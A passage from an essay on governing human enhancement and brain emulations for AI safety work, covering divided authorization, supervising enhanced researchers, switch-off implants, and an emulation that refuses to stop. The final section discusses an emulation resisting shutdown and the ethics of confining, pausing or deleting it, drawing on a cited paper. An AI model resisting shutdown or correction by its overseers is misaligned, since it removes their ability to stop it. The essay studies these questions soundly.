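Corrupting the whole process would take more effort than winning over five members of one panel. But a single donor who paid for the experts, the panel and the monitoring agency could influence all three. Separate offices help only if their members have different employers, sources of money and career prospects. Members should also give up any chance of a place in later rounds, since a procedure that few people would risk this year might be safe and very desirable in five years. The program would lose some good advisers this way, but far fewer than it would under a ban on everyone who worked on it.

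Division also makes it easier to avoid blame. If a recipient turned out to be dangerous, the legislators could say that experts had approved her, the experts could say that they had judged only her competence, and the panel could say that she had won a lottery. The law should therefore make one official accountable for the whole program, including stopping it if another part fails. This would restore some of the concentrated power the scheme was meant to remove, but voters would know whom to dismiss.

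Dividing the decision can stop people from choosing themselves, which is the most direct conflict, and can weaken favoritism, but the experts involved will still have opinions about AI and friends in the field. A divided scheme would still be much better than the panel of nine, provided someone could act on what the monitoring agency found.

### Supervising people who have become more capable

A monitoring agency would have to supervise people who might understand their work far better than its staff did, so it would do better to watch their actions than to judge every idea. An inspector who can't follow a proof can still notice that a researcher has rented a large amount of computing power or sent money to an unknown company. But watching actions wouldn't catch a dangerous flaw in a design that everybody believed was safe.

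Supervisors would also have to resist persuasion, and the rules for stopping the program would affect how many of them a recipient needed to persuade. Suppose three bodies judged independently, and each had an 80 percent chance of recognizing a serious problem. The chance of a pause would be about 99 percent if any one of them could order it, but about 51 percent if all three had to agree. If all three relied on the same report, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and both figures would move toward 80 percent. If the recipients had written that report, each body's chance of recognizing the problem might be below 80 percent.

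A rule that lets any one body order a pause will produce more false alarms. These may be tolerable if a pause does little harm and the bodies can lift it after a hearing, but much less so if it damages a recipient's health or interrupts work that would prevent an emergency.

### Enhancements that can be switched off

A removable brain implant would give the authorizer its best chance of revoking an enhancement. Permission could expire each month unless the bodies renewed it, and the device would then switch to a safe mode. Supervisors would not have to discover a danger before they could act. Engineers would first have to show that an implant could lose its added functions without harming a brain that had adapted to them.

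A recipient could agree beforehand to let an authorizer switch off her implant remotely, and the authorizer could enforce that agreement without touching her. Removing the implant requires surgery, and operating on her after she had changed her mind would be a serious assault even if she had once signed a consent form. A program should therefore rely on switching implants off and offer removal only to people who want it.

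The power to disable a researcher's implant could become a way of controlling her. If her employer held that power, the company could threaten to take away her new abilities when she criticized its AI. An agency with no stake in her conclusions should hold the power instead and give its reasons for using it, and she should be able to appeal.

Even a successful shutdown of the implant would leave the recipient's discoveries in place. Similarly, the Human Genome Project told donors that they could not withdraw their sequences from public databases. The authorizer would therefore need to control the recipient's publications and access to computers from the start, in addition to controlling the implant.

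### Enhancements that cannot be undone

Revoking access to edits of an adult's brain cells or an embryo would mean stopping new treatments and limiting what existing recipients could do. An authorizer could bar an edited adult from a laboratory if she had accepted that condition, but it could not justly imprison her for being too intelligent. A person edited as an embryo would have accepted no conditions. Laws requiring anyone who builds advanced AI to have a license would be fairer, because they would restrict the dangerous activity without singling people out for how they were born.

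An authorizer should therefore treat its permission for a permanent enhancement as final. In the illustration, it could approve two of the ten adults first and observe them for several years before deciding about the other eight. This would limit the number of mistakes, though the first two adults might be enough to cause a disaster. With embryos, the equivalent wait would last until the first children had grown up.

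### An emulation that refuses to stop

An emulation's operator can confine it, copy it or switch it off. These powers make it look easy to control, but Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that using them could seriously wrong the emulation. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her by making her think she has escaped, then erases her memories and alters her mind when she makes a choice it dislikes. It also deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in her treatment, including confinement, surveillance, deception and destruction.

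The paper doesn't rule out treating an emulation ethically, but it puts the burden of justification on the emulation's creators. The company can't easily plead self-defense when it deletes Emma, because it knew the danger before it made her. The paper compares destroying her in advance to assassinating innocent scientists whose abilities might someday cause a catastrophe. Saving a backup doesn't solve the problem, because the backup is another being to whom the company has obligations, and someone may eventually delete it too.

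Unlike Emma, an emulated safety researcher would start with one person's memories and might remember agreeing to a shutdown. That memory makes the earlier agreement more relevant but doesn't settle whether the agreement binds the emulation. Feygin and colleagues ask whether operators may terminate an emulation that stops working because it no longer sees the value of a project. If the emulation is a new person, it never signed the contract. If it is the same person who signed, it should have that person's right to quit, and no court would let an employer kill someone for breaking a contract.

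An operator could also try to make the emulation want to obey. Bradley and Saad reply that such consent comes too late to justify the process that produced it. Someone the operator has deceived or altered may also be unable to give informed consent. The same operator would both change the emulation's mind and decide whether the result counted as consent.

Pausing an emulation is easier to justify than deleting it. If the operator preserved its exact state and could guarantee a restart, a pause would be more like putting someone to sleep against their will than killing them. It would still be a serious interference, and the guarantee might depend on a company that later went bankrupt. The operator could justify a short pause to stop an emulation that was about to cause grave harm, but not storing it indefinitely because it had become inconvenient.

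The emulation should have an advocate and a chance to answer the case against it. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would experience about a year during a nine-hour hearing, so the agency could pause it first, then restart it at ordinary human speed on an isolated computer, where it could speak to its advocate and to a court. If the court found it too dangerous to release, it might have to stay there under decent conditions, at public expense, for as long as the danger lasted.

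Before the first emulation ran, an authorizer should set aside money and computers for emulations that stopped working or lost permission to continue, and limit the number of copies to what it could afford to keep. If the operator made a thousand copies and all of them refused to stop, the agency would have a thousand possible people to confine and hear individually.
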